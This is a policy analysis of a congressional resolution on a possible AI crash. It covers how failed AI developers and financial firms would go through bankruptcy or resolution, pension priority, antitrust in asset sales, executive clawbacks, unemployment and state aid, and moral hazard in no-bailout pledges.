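Under clause 2(A) of Casar's draft, failed AI firms should go through ordinary bankruptcy and failed financial firms through orderly resolution, instead of being rescued. Both processes should promote competition, support workers and consumers, and put pension and retirement fund holders first (2(B)), and executives should face penalties (2(C)). Courts and regulators could carry out 2(A) under existing law, but putting pension funds first, or penalizing executives for risks that were legal, would require new statutes.

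### How an AI company would go through bankruptcy

A company usually begins by filing a petition with a federal bankruptcy court. An automatic stay then stops most creditors from suing, seizing property or collecting old debts. According to *Chapter 11*, the U.S. Courts' guide to reorganization, the existing managers normally stay in charge. They can keep serving customers and paying everyday bills, but they need the judge's permission to sell a large part of the business or take out a major loan. The judge can let a new lender be repaid before the company's other unsecured creditors, which helps a company that has just defaulted find cash. An AI developer would need that cash quickly, because it can't serve customers without electricity and computing.

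Only the company may propose a plan for its debts during the first 120 days, which the judge can extend to 18 months. Creditors who would get less than their contracts promise vote on the plan in classes. A class accepts if more than half of its voting creditors agree, holding at least two-thirds of the claims by value. In a typical reorganization, lenders exchange some of their debt for shares in the reorganized company, and the old shareholders lose theirs. If the business can't survive, its managers can liquidate it under Chapter 11, or a trustee can do so under Chapter 7.

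Scherer is right that a technology company can spend months in Chapter 11 without freezing anyone's deposits, but the delay could still ruin an AI developer. Much of its value lies in its model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that AI assets lose value rapidly as newer models appear. A model that led the market when its developer filed could be far behind 18 months later, and the engineers who could have improved it are free to leave.

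Courts have little experience with bankrupt AI companies. Builder.ai's parent company entered Chapter 7 bankruptcy in June 2025, in what Baker Donelson calls the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle. But the case mostly concerned alleged fraud, so it did little to settle how courts will treat model weights and training data.

### The order of payment

Secured lenders are paid first, up to the value of the property that backs their loans. The costs of the bankruptcy case and claims that Congress has given priority, such as recent wages up to a cap, are paid next. Other unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims, and shareholders get something only if money is left after that. Some startup investors rank between general unsecured creditors and shareholders. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes a case in which this happened to holders of SAFEs, contracts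 that startups often use to raise money before setting a share price.

Suppose an AI developer has assets worth $60 billion and owes $40 billion to secured lenders and $50 billion to unsecured creditors. If we ignore the costs of the case, the secured lenders are repaid in full, which leaves $20 billion for the unsecured creditors, or 40 cents on the dollar. Shareholders get nothing.

This assumes the secured lenders' collateral is worth at least $40 billion. If they lent against chips that are now worth only $30 billion, they would take that amount and claim the remaining $10 billion alongside the unsecured creditors. The developer's other $30 billion of assets would have to cover $60 billion of claims. Unsecured creditors would get 50 cents on the dollar, and the secured lenders would recover $35 billion in total.

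### Computing contracts and leases

Many of an AI developer's largest obligations are promises to buy computing. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for computing even if it goes unused. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom’s Hidden Payment Schedule* points out that payments generally start when the supplier delivers the capacity, and that a gigawatt-scale data center can take two to three years to build. A developer could therefore go bankrupt before its largest payments come due.

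The law firm Baker Donelson classes cloud and chip-rental agreements as executory contracts, meaning both sides still have substantial duties to perform. Under Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company can keep such a contract with the judge's approval if it makes up any missed payments and shows that it can meet its future obligations. It can also transfer the contract to a buyer or reject it. The supplier usually cannot cancel just because its customer went bankrupt. If the company rejects the contract, the supplier gets an unsecured claim for damages, as though the company had broken the contract just before filing for bankruptcy.

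Suppose the developer in the example had also promised to pay $5 billion a year for ten more years, for computing that the supplier can now resell for only $2 billion a year. If the developer rejects the contract, the supplier loses $3 billion a year, or $30 billion in total, ignoring interest. Unsecured claims rise to $80 billion, and the payment to each creditor falls from 40 cents on the dollar to 25. The supplier gets $7.5 billion, and the reorganized company is freed from the $50 billion commitment. An emergency federal loan would have left that commitment in place.

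Leases of buildings have tighter rules. The company has 120 days to decide whether to keep a lease, and the judge can add only 90 more without the landlord's consent, so it might have to choose its data centers long before it has a plan for the business. Barnes Walker's *Section 365* explains that if the company rejects a lease, the landlord's damages are capped at the greater of one year's rent or 15 percent of the remaining lease, up to three years' rent. On a lease with ten years left at $1 billion a year, the landlord could claim $1.5 billion, and if creditors received 40 cents on the dollar, it would get $600 million. The cap does not apply to contracts for computing services, so lawyers would have good reason to fight over whether a data-center contract is a lease or a service contract.

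These losses could push suppliers into bankruptcy too. In Bisnow's *Booming AI Startups Concern Some Data Center Executives*, the data-center lawyer Jeffrey Moerdler compares neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, to the coworking company WeWork. He says neoclouds sign 15-year leases while their customers commit for three years at most.

A data center often belongs to a separate company, which the technology firm and its lenders set up so that the firm's other creditors cannot claim or sell the building. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) describes one such company, which borrowed about $27 billion for Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana and owns the data center it leases to Meta. If the tenant in such a deal went bankrupt, the lenders to the building's owner could lose the rent they were counting on.

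### Putting pension funds first

A pension fund that held shares in the example's developer would get nothing. Other pension funds are lenders. Quinn Emanuel reports that an Ohio carpenters' pension plan sued Oracle as a bondholder in January 2026, and that New York and Pennsylvania state pension plans have invested in a fund that finances data centers. The bondholder could expect 40 cents on the dollar if its bonds were unsecured, while a fund that made secured loans might recover everything.

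A judge could not rearrange the order of payment to help outside pension funds that had invested in a failed company. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Life Cycle of a Chapter 11 Debtor* (2003) explains that Congress decides which claims rank ahead of other unsecured claims. In Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp. (2017), the Supreme Court held that a judge cannot end a bankruptcy case with payments that skip priority creditors without their consent. Congress gives priority, up to a cap, to contributions that a bankrupt company owes to its own workers' benefit plans, including pensions, but not to the claims of outside pension funds that invested in the company.

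To help pension funds that hold bonds, Congress could add their claims to the priority list in section 507 of the Bankruptcy Code. Helping those that hold shares would be a much bigger change, because Congress would also have to amend the rules that put shareholders last. Suppose pension funds had paid $5 billion for the developer's shares and a new law refunded that money before unsecured creditors were paid. Only $15 billion would remain for those creditors, who would get 30 cents on the dollar instead of 40. A pension fund that had bought the developer's bonds would therefore lose money to reimburse one that had bought its shares.

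Investors could also exploit a priority based on who owns a claim. A hedge fund with a bond worth 40 cents on the dollar could sell it for 80 to a pension fund, which would then collect 100. Congress could prevent this by counting only pension funds that held their claims before the bankruptcy. It would still have to decide how to treat mutual funds, which hold retirement savings alongside other money.

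The sponsors may have meant something milder, since 2(B) is about how officials administer the process. The U.S. trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appoints a committee to represent unsecured creditors. The committee is ordinarily made up of the creditors with the seven largest unsecured claims. Existing law would let a pension fund on the committee help negotiate the plan, which would give retirement savers a say but no extra money.

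### Failed banks and large financial firms

A bank's depositors need their money within days, so Congress keeps banks out of bankruptcy court. When a regulator closes a bank, usually on a Friday, the FDIC takes over and often tries to sell the deposits and much of the business to another bank by Monday. Depositors are repaid before other unsecured creditors. If the $60 billion firm in the example were a bank and $20 billion of its unsecured claims were deposits, the depositors would be repaid in full and the other unsecured creditors would get nothing. Congress gave depositors this priority nationally in 1993, so it could in principle give pension funds priority too.

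The Dodd-Frank Act created a similar process for other large financial firms. The government has never used it.

| | AI company | Bank | Other large financial firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Chapter 11 or Chapter 7 | FDIC receivership | Dodd-Frank orderly liquidation |
| Who starts it | The company, or sometimes its creditors | Usually the bank's regulator | The Treasury secretary, in consultation with the president |
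| Who runs it | Managers or a trustee, under a judge | FDIC | FDIC |
| Do creditors vote? | Yes, in Chapter 11 | No | No |
| Main source of emergency cash | Private lenders | An insurance fund that banks pay for | A Treasury loan |

The sponsors distinguish too sharply between AI firms and financial firms. The Treasury secretary can start the Dodd-Frank process only after finding that a firm's failure under other laws would seriously harm financial stability. Most private credit funds would therefore go through ordinary bankruptcy, as an AI company would, while state regulators handle failed insurers.

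Orderly resolution can also involve large public loans. During the first 30 days, the FDIC can borrow an amount equal to up to 10 percent of the failed firm's total assets from the Treasury, so up to $10 billion for a firm with $100 billion in assets. It must repay the loan from the firm's assets and, if those fall short, by charging creditors who received extra payments and large financial companies. The sponsors evidently accept such loans, since they endorse the process "as laid out in statute".

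### Selling failed firms to their rivals

The sponsors also want to keep these bankruptcies from further concentrating market power. A judge who approves a sale mainly wants a good price for creditors, and the highest bidder will often be one of the largest technology companies. According to the Open Markets Institute, eight American technology companies were together worth $22 trillion in March 2026, or 36 percent of the S&P 500. Few other buyers could pay $60 billion for an AI developer.

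The same companies could also be Anthropic's largest creditors. Dayen attributes $161 billion of Anthropic's commitments to Broadcom, $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $86 billion to Nvidia and $31 billion to Microsoft. If Anthropic failed and rejected all these contracts, and damages were proportional to the commitments, Google and Amazon would hold 44 percent of the five companies' claims. If those claims formed one class, the two could stop the class from accepting a plan that kept Anthropic independent.

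Some contracts would transfer capacity to a large company without an auction. Google has promised more than $5 billion to back the data-center leases of Fluidstack, a neocloud, according to Quinn Emanuel. Under the deal for a site in upstate New York, Google must pay a termination fee or take over the leases if Fluidstack becomes insolvent.

Antitrust law still applies in bankruptcy. The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The government has 15 days, instead of the usual 30, for its initial review of a bankruptcy sale, but it can extend the review by asking for more information.

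A buyer can respond to an antitrust challenge with the failing-firm defense, which assumes that a merger does little harm if the company would have left the market anyway. In Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States (1969), the Supreme Court required proof that the company was probably about to fail, had little hope of reorganizing and had no other available buyer. The federal antitrust agencies have long counted any offer above liquidation value as a reasonable alternative if it would do less harm to competition than the proposed merger.

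Suppose a technology giant bids $60 billion for the developer in the example, a group of smaller investors bids $50 billion, and selling the assets piecemeal would bring $35 billion. The giant could not rely on the defense, because the smaller bid exceeds the liquidation value. But the smaller bid would leave only $10 billion for unsecured creditors, who would get 20 cents on the dollar instead of 40. If pension funds held the unsecured bonds, protecting competition would cost them half of what they would recover from the giant's bid. The sponsors ask for both goals in 2(B) without ranking them.

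If a failed company has enough paying customers, its creditors could avoid this conflict by taking shares in a reorganized company that stays independent. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash* suggests turning stranded data centers into a public cloud. This would keep the largest companies from acquiring them, but the government would have to buy them, and if it overpaid, it would be bailing out their lenders.

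Large companies can also get much of what a merger would give them without merging. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and paid to license its models. If a rival hired a failing developer's engineers in the same way, a judge might have no sale to refuse.

### Illegal conduct and excessive risks

The penalties the sponsors propose in 2(C) would apply to senior executives "found to have taken excessive risks, violated fiduciary duties, or acted unlawfully". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on behalf of the company. This wording covers much more conduct than Casar and Luckey describe. In his statement for the Congressional Progressive Caucus, Casar mentioned only executives who commit fraud, and Luckey describes the penalties as a response to unlawful conduct.

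Taking a large risk is not in itself illegal. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, rarely second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored the danger in subprime mortgages, because failing to foresee a business risk is different from failing to stop lawbreaking. He let one claim proceed, over the chief executive's departure package of about $68 million. An AI executive who borrows $10 billion for data centers and tells investors honestly about the danger has probably broken no law, even if the company fails, but one who hides that customers are canceling may have committed fraud.

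Holding someone "fully accountable under civil and criminal law" means little if all they did was take an excessive risk. Congress could change the law, but it would need a way to judge a risk other than by its outcome. Suppose a $10 billion data center has an 80 percent chance of being worth $20 billion and a 20 percent chance of being worth $2 billion. Its average value is $16.4 billion, so building it is reasonable, but one such project in five would look reckless afterwards. The Constitution also forbids Congress from criminalizing past conduct, so any new criminal law would have to pass before the risks it covers are taken.

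Fraud may still turn out to be common. Vanderbilt Law School notes that almost all previous bubbles led to significant federal fraud prosecutions, with 2008 the famous exception.

### Yachts, bunkers and executive pay

The sponsors say executives should give up assets including mansions, vacation homes, private aircraft, yachts, luxury vehicles, art and survival bunkers. Manríquez reports that their list also covers golden parachutes (large payments to departing executives) and unvested equity (shares they have not yet earned).

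Courts can already take most of this from people convicted of fraud. A judge can order them to forfeit the proceeds of the crime and property bought with those proceeds, though forfeiture is meant to take the gains only once. In 2024 a judge ordered Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to forfeit $11 billion. The sponsors want to go further and have executives return their gains "together with everything those gains purchased". Taken literally, this wording means that an executive who gained $100 million and spent $30 million of it on a yacht would owe $100 million and the yacht, plus penalties.

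Several other rules allow the recovery of pay without a criminal conviction:

- Under a 2022 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, a listed company that corrects its accounts must recover excess incentive pay from the previous three years, even if the executives did nothing wrong. If an executive received a $10 million bonus and the correct figures would have justified $4 million, the company must recover $6 million. Salary and shares that depend only on length of service are exempt.
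- Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, if misconduct leads to a correction, the SEC can make the chief executive and chief financial officer repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares.
- In bankruptcy, according to the U.S. Courts guide, the company or a trustee can sometimes recover payments that directors and officers received in the year before filing. State law often allows a longer period.
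- In a Dodd-Frank liquidation, the FDIC can recover two years' pay from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure. There is no time limit in cases of fraud.

The Dodd-Frank rule comes closest to what the sponsors want, because it can cover mismanagement that was not criminal. But it does not apply to AI developers, or even to ordinary bank failures. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for a bill to let the FDIC recover pay from executives of failed banks, but the full Senate did not vote on it in that Congress. The SEC's 2022 rule covers only listed companies, so it did not apply to Anthropic until its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and it still does not apply to OpenAI.

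In 2005, Congress limited the severance that bankrupt companies can give executives. An executive can receive severance only if it is part of a program for all full-time employees and is no more than ten times the average severance given to nonmanagement employees that year. The law also bars most bonuses meant to keep executives from leaving. Companies can avoid these limits by paying executives before filing for bankruptcy. The Government Accountability Office found that 42 companies that filed in fiscal year 2020 had awarded executives a total of about $165 million in retention bonuses shortly beforehand.

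An AI founder's wealth is mostly in shares, which become worthless if the company fails. Most of what the founder keeps is money from shares sold earlier to other investors, which the bankruptcy rules generally don't cover because it never belonged to the company. Even large recoveries would do little for creditors. If the developer in the example recovered $500 million from its executives, unsecured creditors would get 41 cents on the dollar instead of 40. The main reason for such penalties is therefore to deter other executives.

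## The aid it supports for workers, retirees and households

Recovering executives' pay would raise little money for the people a crash hurts, so Casar and Waters want the federal government to help. In the resolution's long title, they call for support for "all harmed Americans". The Congressional Progressive Caucus announcement and Manríquez's account of the introduced text list what that support would include. The table below compares the list with what existing law provides in a downturn.

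| What the House would support | What existing law provides without a new vote |
|---|---|
| Federal spending to create jobs | No program that grows in a recession |
| Protection of state and local services and jobs | Medicaid grants that rise with enrollment, but no general aid |
| Robust unemployment insurance | Regular benefits, plus extra weeks in states that meet a trigger |
| Nutrition aid | Food stamps for households whose incomes fall far enough |
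| Housing and rental assistance | Mostly fixed budgets, so many eligible households get nothing |
| Protection for pension and retirement savers | Insurance for private-sector pensions, but none for investment losses |
| Automatic stabilizers | Unemployment insurance, food stamps and lower tax bills |
| Reforms to prevent later bubbles | Disclosure rules that mainly cover listed companies |

Manríquez adds targeted aid for low-income households, people near retirement and underserved communities. Most of this is ordinary anti-recession policy that Congress could adopt whether or not AI caused the recession.

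### How a crash would reach households

Stock ownership is common in the United States but very unequal. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58 percent of families owned shares directly or through funds and retirement accounts. The richest tenth of households hold close to 90 percent of household stock wealth, and the poorer half hold about 1 percent.

In the same survey, 54 percent of families had a retirement account, with a median balance of $87,000. A family with that balance and 60 percent of it in stocks would lose about $21,000 if the market fell by 40 percent. A 35-year-old has decades to recover and can keep buying shares at the lower price. A retiree who draws $15,000 a year from a $300,000 account would be hurt more if the balance fell to $200,000, because the same withdrawal would rise from 5 percent of the account to 7.5 percent.

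People who own no shares could still lose their jobs if AI share prices fell. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimated that households cut their yearly spending by about 3.2 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. If American households lost $10 trillion on AI shares, they would spend about $320 billion less a year, or roughly 1 percent of GDP. Restaurants, builders and shops would lose much of that income. For the poorer half of the country, job loss is a bigger danger than the fall in share prices.

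Pension funds have both kinds of exposure that worry the sponsors, through stocks and through private credit. A fund with 40 percent of its money in an S&P 500 index fund would have about 14 percent of it in the eight technology companies that made up 36 percent of the index in March 2026. Some funds have also moved further into private credit. In 2024 CalPERS, the California public employees' fund and the country's largest public pension fund, raised its target for private credit from 5 to 8 percent of its assets. Only part of that money goes to AI companies and data centers, and the funds rarely publish how much.

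### How extended unemployment benefits switch on

An automatic stabilizer works through rules Congress has already written. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), spending on unemployment benefits rises in a recession, while revenue from the payroll taxes that fund them falls. Both effects leave more money in the economy and reverse when hiring recovers.

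The Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026) projects about $46 billion of spending in fiscal 2027, based on roughly 6.1 million people receiving $487 a week for 15.5 weeks. If a crash doubled the number of people and each needed 20 weeks, spending would rise to about $119 billion without any action by Congress.

Most states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks. A federal law from 1970 adds up to 13 or 20 weeks of extended benefits when unemployment in a state is high enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026), three kinds of trigger can start them:

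- Every state must pay 13 extra weeks if its insured unemployment rate averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. The insured rate counts people drawing regular benefits as a share of workers covered by the system.
- A state may choose to pay 13 weeks whenever the insured rate reaches 6 percent, whatever it was in earlier years.
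- A state may also choose a trigger based on its total unemployment rate. It then pays 13 weeks at 6.5 percent or 20 weeks at 8 percent, as long as the rate is at least 110 percent of what it was in the same period of either of the previous two years.

The comparison with earlier years can end the benefits too soon. Suppose unemployment in a state with the third trigger jumps from 4 percent to 7 and stays there. For the first two years, the state passes the comparison because the rate was 4 percent in at least one of the two earlier years. By the third year, both earlier rates are 7 percent, so the current rate would have to reach 7.7 percent. The extra benefits then stop for everyone, even people partway through their 13 weeks, although unemployment hasn't fallen.

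The insured unemployment rate leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits, so it can fall in a long slump even if they haven't found work.

States also have a reason to avoid the optional triggers, because they normally pay half the cost of extended benefits. During the pandemic, when the federal government paid the full cost, 13 states adopted a trigger based on total unemployment but arranged for it to expire with the federal money. No state has paid extended benefits for any week of unemployment since April 2022.

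Congress has usually filled the gap itself by creating temporary extra benefits, which it has done nine times since 1958, most recently in 2020. The extended program is therefore a weak example of the automatic help the sponsors want, because people still depend on a vote in Congress during a serious recession.

Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, has a bill that would fix much of this. The *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (Bennet's office, 2025) would start extended benefits in a state once its total unemployment rate averaged 5.5 percent over three months. The trigger based on the insured unemployment rate would no longer require a comparison with earlier years, and that rate would include people on extended benefits (summary from Bennet's office, 2025). Members would have known much more about what they were supporting if Casar and Waters had named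 a trigger like these rather than just "automatic economic stabilizers."

Even with a good trigger, many people would get little. Most states replace half of a worker's wages up to a cap, which in July 2025 ranged from $235 a week in Mississippi to $1,051 in Massachusetts. An engineer who earned $3,000 a week would get 35 percent of that in Massachusetts and 8 percent in Mississippi. A self-employed electrician who wired data centers would generally get nothing.

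### What the 2020 and 2021 benefits did

In the spring of 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. *Consumption Effects of Unemployment Insurance during the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Farrell, Ganong and colleagues, 2020) used the bank records of JPMorgan Chase customers to measure how spending changed. Customers who kept their jobs cut their spending by about 10 percent, while those receiving unemployment benefits raised theirs by about 10 percent. Those who had lost their jobs but were still waiting for benefits cut their spending by about 20 percent. The comparison between the two unemployed groups is the most useful, because the main difference between them was whether the money had arrived.

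The supplement was also so large that about three-quarters of eligible workers could collect more than their lost wages, according to an estimate by Ganong, Noel and Vavra. Such benefits might well discourage people from taking jobs. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2021) tested this by comparing unemployed workers in 22 states that ended the federal supplements early, in June 2021, with similar workers in states that kept paying.

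Over about eight weeks, the cuts reduced the share of these workers on benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share with jobs by 4.4 points, or about one more person in work for every eight who came off benefits. The average worker lost $278 a week in benefits, earned $14 more and spent $145 less.

Critics of generous benefits were therefore right that some people had put off working, but the effect was small next to the fall in spending. Employers were hiring eagerly in 2021. After an AI crash there would be fewer jobs to turn down, so benefits would probably discourage work even less.

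Paying aid quickly makes improper payments more likely, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that the estimated rate of improper unemployment payments has been above 10 percent in 17 of the past 20 years, and that the pandemic programs made the problem worse.

### Aid to state and local governments

Casar's draft says state and local employment took more than ten years to recover from the Great Recession. Nearly every state must balance its operating budget, so when tax revenue falls in a recession, it has to cut spending or raise taxes, and both deepen the recession.

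The 2009 stimulus law sent states $88 billion by paying a larger share of Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Its effect is hard to measure because states in worse trouble received more, which can make the aid look ineffective. Chodorow-Reich, Feiveson and colleagues (2012), in *Does State Fiscal Relief During Recessions Increase Employment?*, avoided this problem by using each state's Medicaid spending before the recession. States with large programs received more money for reasons that had little to do with how badly the recession hit them. Each extra $100,000 produced 3.8 jobs lasting a year, or about $26,000 per job. Most of those jobs were outside government, health and education.

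The pandemic aid preserved far fewer jobs per dollar. *Was Pandemic Fiscal Relief Effective Fiscal Stimulus?* (Clemens, Hoxie and Veuger, 2022) estimated that the federal government spent $855,000 for each state or local government job it preserved for a year, and found little effect on the wider economy. The estimate relies on the fact that small states have more members of Congress per resident and received more aid per resident. The two figures count different jobs, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Timing probably explains more of it, because state revenue recovered quickly and much of the later money went to governments that no longer needed it to avoid layoffs.

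An AI crash could look more like 2009, especially in California, which depends heavily on income taxes on stock gains and technology pay. In mid-2026, California was also the only state that still owed the federal government money for unemployment benefits, a debt of $18.7 billion. The evidence favors aid that rises and falls with a state's unemployment rate rather than a large fixed sum, but the sponsors do not say which they want.

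Pension losses would strain these budgets further. State and local pensions mostly promise a set payment, so if investments fall short, the government usually has to contribute more. If a fund lost $10 billion and the state made it up over 20 years at 7 percent interest, the state would pay about $940 million a year from the budget that funds schools and police.

### What federal pension insurance covers

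The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal agency, insures traditional pensions in the private sector. If an employer goes bankrupt and its pension plan does not have enough money, the agency pays retirees their pensions up to a limit. In 2025 the limit was about $7,400 a month for someone who started collecting at 65. The limit is far lower for plans that several employers run jointly with a union, at $12,870 a year for a worker with 30 years of service.

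The agency does not insure state and local pensions. It also does not cover 401(k) plans or individual retirement accounts, where savers bear investment losses themselves. A separate fund helps customers whose shares go missing when a brokerage fails, but it does not cover a fall in share prices. Federal insurance would therefore do little for most people who lost retirement savings in an AI crash.

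Congress has gone beyond the insurance before, voting in 2021 to give taxpayer funds to joint union pension plans that were running out of money. The largest grant, $35.8 billion, went to the Central States Pension Fund, which covers more than 350,000 people, many of them truck drivers. Without the grant, members' benefits would have fallen by about 60 percent.

### Whether protecting savers would be a bailout

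A person with an index fund is a part owner of Nvidia, Microsoft and the other companies in it. If the government refunded that person's losses, it would be bailing out the companies' owners.

Supporters of a refund can fairly reply that most savers never chose to invest in AI. Their employers enrolled them in plans that put their money in default funds, which bought whatever was in the index. These savers set no terms for data-center loans, so punishing them would do little to make anyone more careful. Retirees also cannot earn the money back.

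Opponents of a refund reply that these savers also kept the gains from the boom. A refund in proportion to losses would give the most money to the people who owned the most stock. At 30 cents on each dollar of shares, someone with $1 million in stocks would receive $300,000 and someone with $20,000 would receive $6,000. The 42 percent of families with no stock would receive nothing but would help pay for the refund as taxpayers.

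Professional managers would respond to the incentive too. Suppose a pension fund can earn 5 percent on safe bonds or 11 percent on loans to data centers. On $1 billion, the riskier loans bring in an extra $60 million a year as long as borrowers keep paying. If the fund expects the government to cover its losses, it has a strong reason to choose the loans. This is the same moral hazard the sponsors object to when the lender is a bank.

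The critics have the better argument against refunds, but not against all help for retirees. Congress could pay $6,000 to every retired household below an income limit, or strengthen the insurance that pension plans pay premiums for. Neither measure would depend on how much AI stock a person had owned. The resolution's phrase "protection of pension and retirement fund holders" covers refunds as well as these measures, so a member who votes for it could later defend either approach.

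### Who counts as harmed, and who would pay

The sponsors' summary contains no dollar amounts, no source of money and no rule for deciding who was "harmed". The missing amounts matter most, because "robust unemployment insurance" could describe spending on the scale of either the regular system or the pandemic programs. The three largest pandemic unemployment programs together cost about $661 billion, more than 14 times what the Congressional Budget Office expects the regular system to cost in 2027.

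The lack of a funding source is less serious, because the government normally borrows in a recession, and raising taxes on households then would undo some of the benefit. Rep. Casar's August bill, which addresses the related problem of AI layoffs, does have a funding source. It would tax large AI companies to pay for a new agency that would create jobs to offset those layoffs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). That tax would suit a future in which AI companies prosper by replacing workers. In a crash, it would raise less money just as more people needed the jobs, unless the government had saved some of the revenue beforehand.

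Deciding who was harmed by AI in particular would be difficult. The group might include an engineer whose employer went bankrupt, a cook whose restaurant lost customers, a family paying for a power plant that no data center needs, and someone who borrowed to buy Nvidia shares. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, used a similar test. The Labor Department had to find that trade had contributed to each group's layoffs before the workers could get help. Congress let the program's authorization expire in June 2022.

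Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids most of this because officials don't have to determine what caused the recession. The cook and the engineer can both claim benefits if they meet the usual rules. The more broadly the sponsors mean "harmed," the stronger their case for programs that require lost income rather than proof that AI caused the loss.

### Reforms to prevent the next bubble

The sponsors also want "additional transparency and accountability requirements". Luckey reports that they want these to cover the industry's debts, the financing of data centers and the deals between technology companies and their lenders. Vanderbilt Law School proposes more specific rules. It wants Congress to prohibit large debt deals that hide where the capital comes from, end undisclosed debt-shifting and require companies to disclose every data-center deal.

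A Senate bill proposed in June already covers part of this. It would have the Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), by the Alternative Credit Council, a trade group for private lenders, explains that banks, insurers and funds would report debt and shares connected to AI hardware and physical infrastructure. The office would then report to Congress.

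The data would help officials see whether the same few insurers backed many data-center loans. The Open Markets Institute says weak disclosure hid much of the danger before 2008. But private loans rarely trade, so officials could not judge their value without also knowing what the borrowers earned and when their debts came due. Officials would need that information before a crash, while lenders could still raise capital or stop making the loans.

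## The free-market case for it, and whether a pledge can deter rescues

The sponsors' refusal to rescue AI companies appeals to some people who would dislike most of the rest of the resolution. On October 30, the day after Casar and Waters introduced it, Bolt wrote on Townhall that Democrats had "suddenly discovered the virtues of the free market". The headline urged Republicans to embrace the idea.

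He argues that companies should be responsible for their failures as well as their successes. Investors who don't expect a bailout have more reason to check whether a valuation makes sense, and executives have more reason to decide carefully. He thinks this discipline would give the country a competitive AI industry. He worries that it is already weakening, because the administration considered OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake, and a government that owned part of a company might not let it fail. He cites the rescue of General Motors and Chrysler as a warning, and associates government stakes and bailouts with weak competition, poor quality and higher prices.

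The free-market case supports only the refusal of rescues, not paying for rental assistance or public jobs, or taking an executive's art collection. A small-government conservative could accept it and still vote against the resolution. It also addresses only AI companies, not the banks and private lenders that clause 1 covers, whose failure can do far more damage to people who never dealt with them.

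### Other critics on the right

Daniel Horowitz, a conservative columnist, is angrier with his own side. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) recalls that the bailouts of 2008 and 2009 helped create the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement. He thinks Washington is drifting toward more bailouts and writes that this time "Republicans are leading the charge."

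Much of the criticism from the right is about government ownership. Kyrylenko (2026) objects in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that public stakes in AI would concentrate more power in Washington. A Blaze Media column predicts that a public stake in OpenAI would leave Americans backing another "too big to fail" bubble, since government programs rarely end. Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, argues that AI companies that cannot survive market discipline "buy political immunity instead". On ownership, these critics go further than Casar and Waters, because clause 1 does not cover a stake in a solvent company.

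Some on the left also want to stop federal support before a crash. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, object to a construction-permit bill's favors for the AI industry. They and free-market supporters of the resolution would probably disagree about regulation, though. In September, *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026) warned that new rules could entrench the largest AI companies, while the resolution's sponsors want more oversight of those companies.

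### Why a bad bet can pay

Bolt's point about careful investors is the moral hazard argument, and its strength depends on how likely people think a rescue is. Suppose a company can make a bet with a 60 percent chance of gaining $100 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $200 million. The bet loses $20 million on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20), so a sensible company would decline it.

Now suppose the government would cover the whole loss with probability q. The average result becomes −20 + 80q, which is positive once q exceeds 25 percent. The bet is as wasteful as before, but taxpayers now bear part of the cost.

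A pledge helps only if it lowers q, the expected chance of rescue, below that level. A cut from 30 to 20 percent would stop the bet, but a larger cut from 60 to 40 percent would not, because the company would still expect to gain $12 million.

The example assumes that the company's owners bear the full loss when no rescue comes, but shareholders can lose only what they put in. If they put in $80 million and lenders would bear the other $120 million, the bet gains shareholders $28 million on average even without a bailout, at the lenders' expense. Lenders who see this will charge more interest. They lose $48 million on average, so to break even they need an extra $80 million each time the bet succeeds, which returns the shareholders to an average loss of $20 million.

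Lenders who expect a rescue will charge less interest. In this version, the bet becomes profitable for shareholders once lenders think their chance of being rescued is above about 42 percent, even if shareholders would get nothing. Wiping out shareholders therefore doesn't remove moral hazard unless lenders also believe they could lose money.

### Why officials break promises

Any no-bailout promise is hard to keep because refusing help, the best policy before a crisis, often looks like the worst one during it. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using houses on a flood plain as one example. A government that doesn't want people to build there should announce that it will never pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them may be worth the cost, and people who foresee this will build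 anyway.

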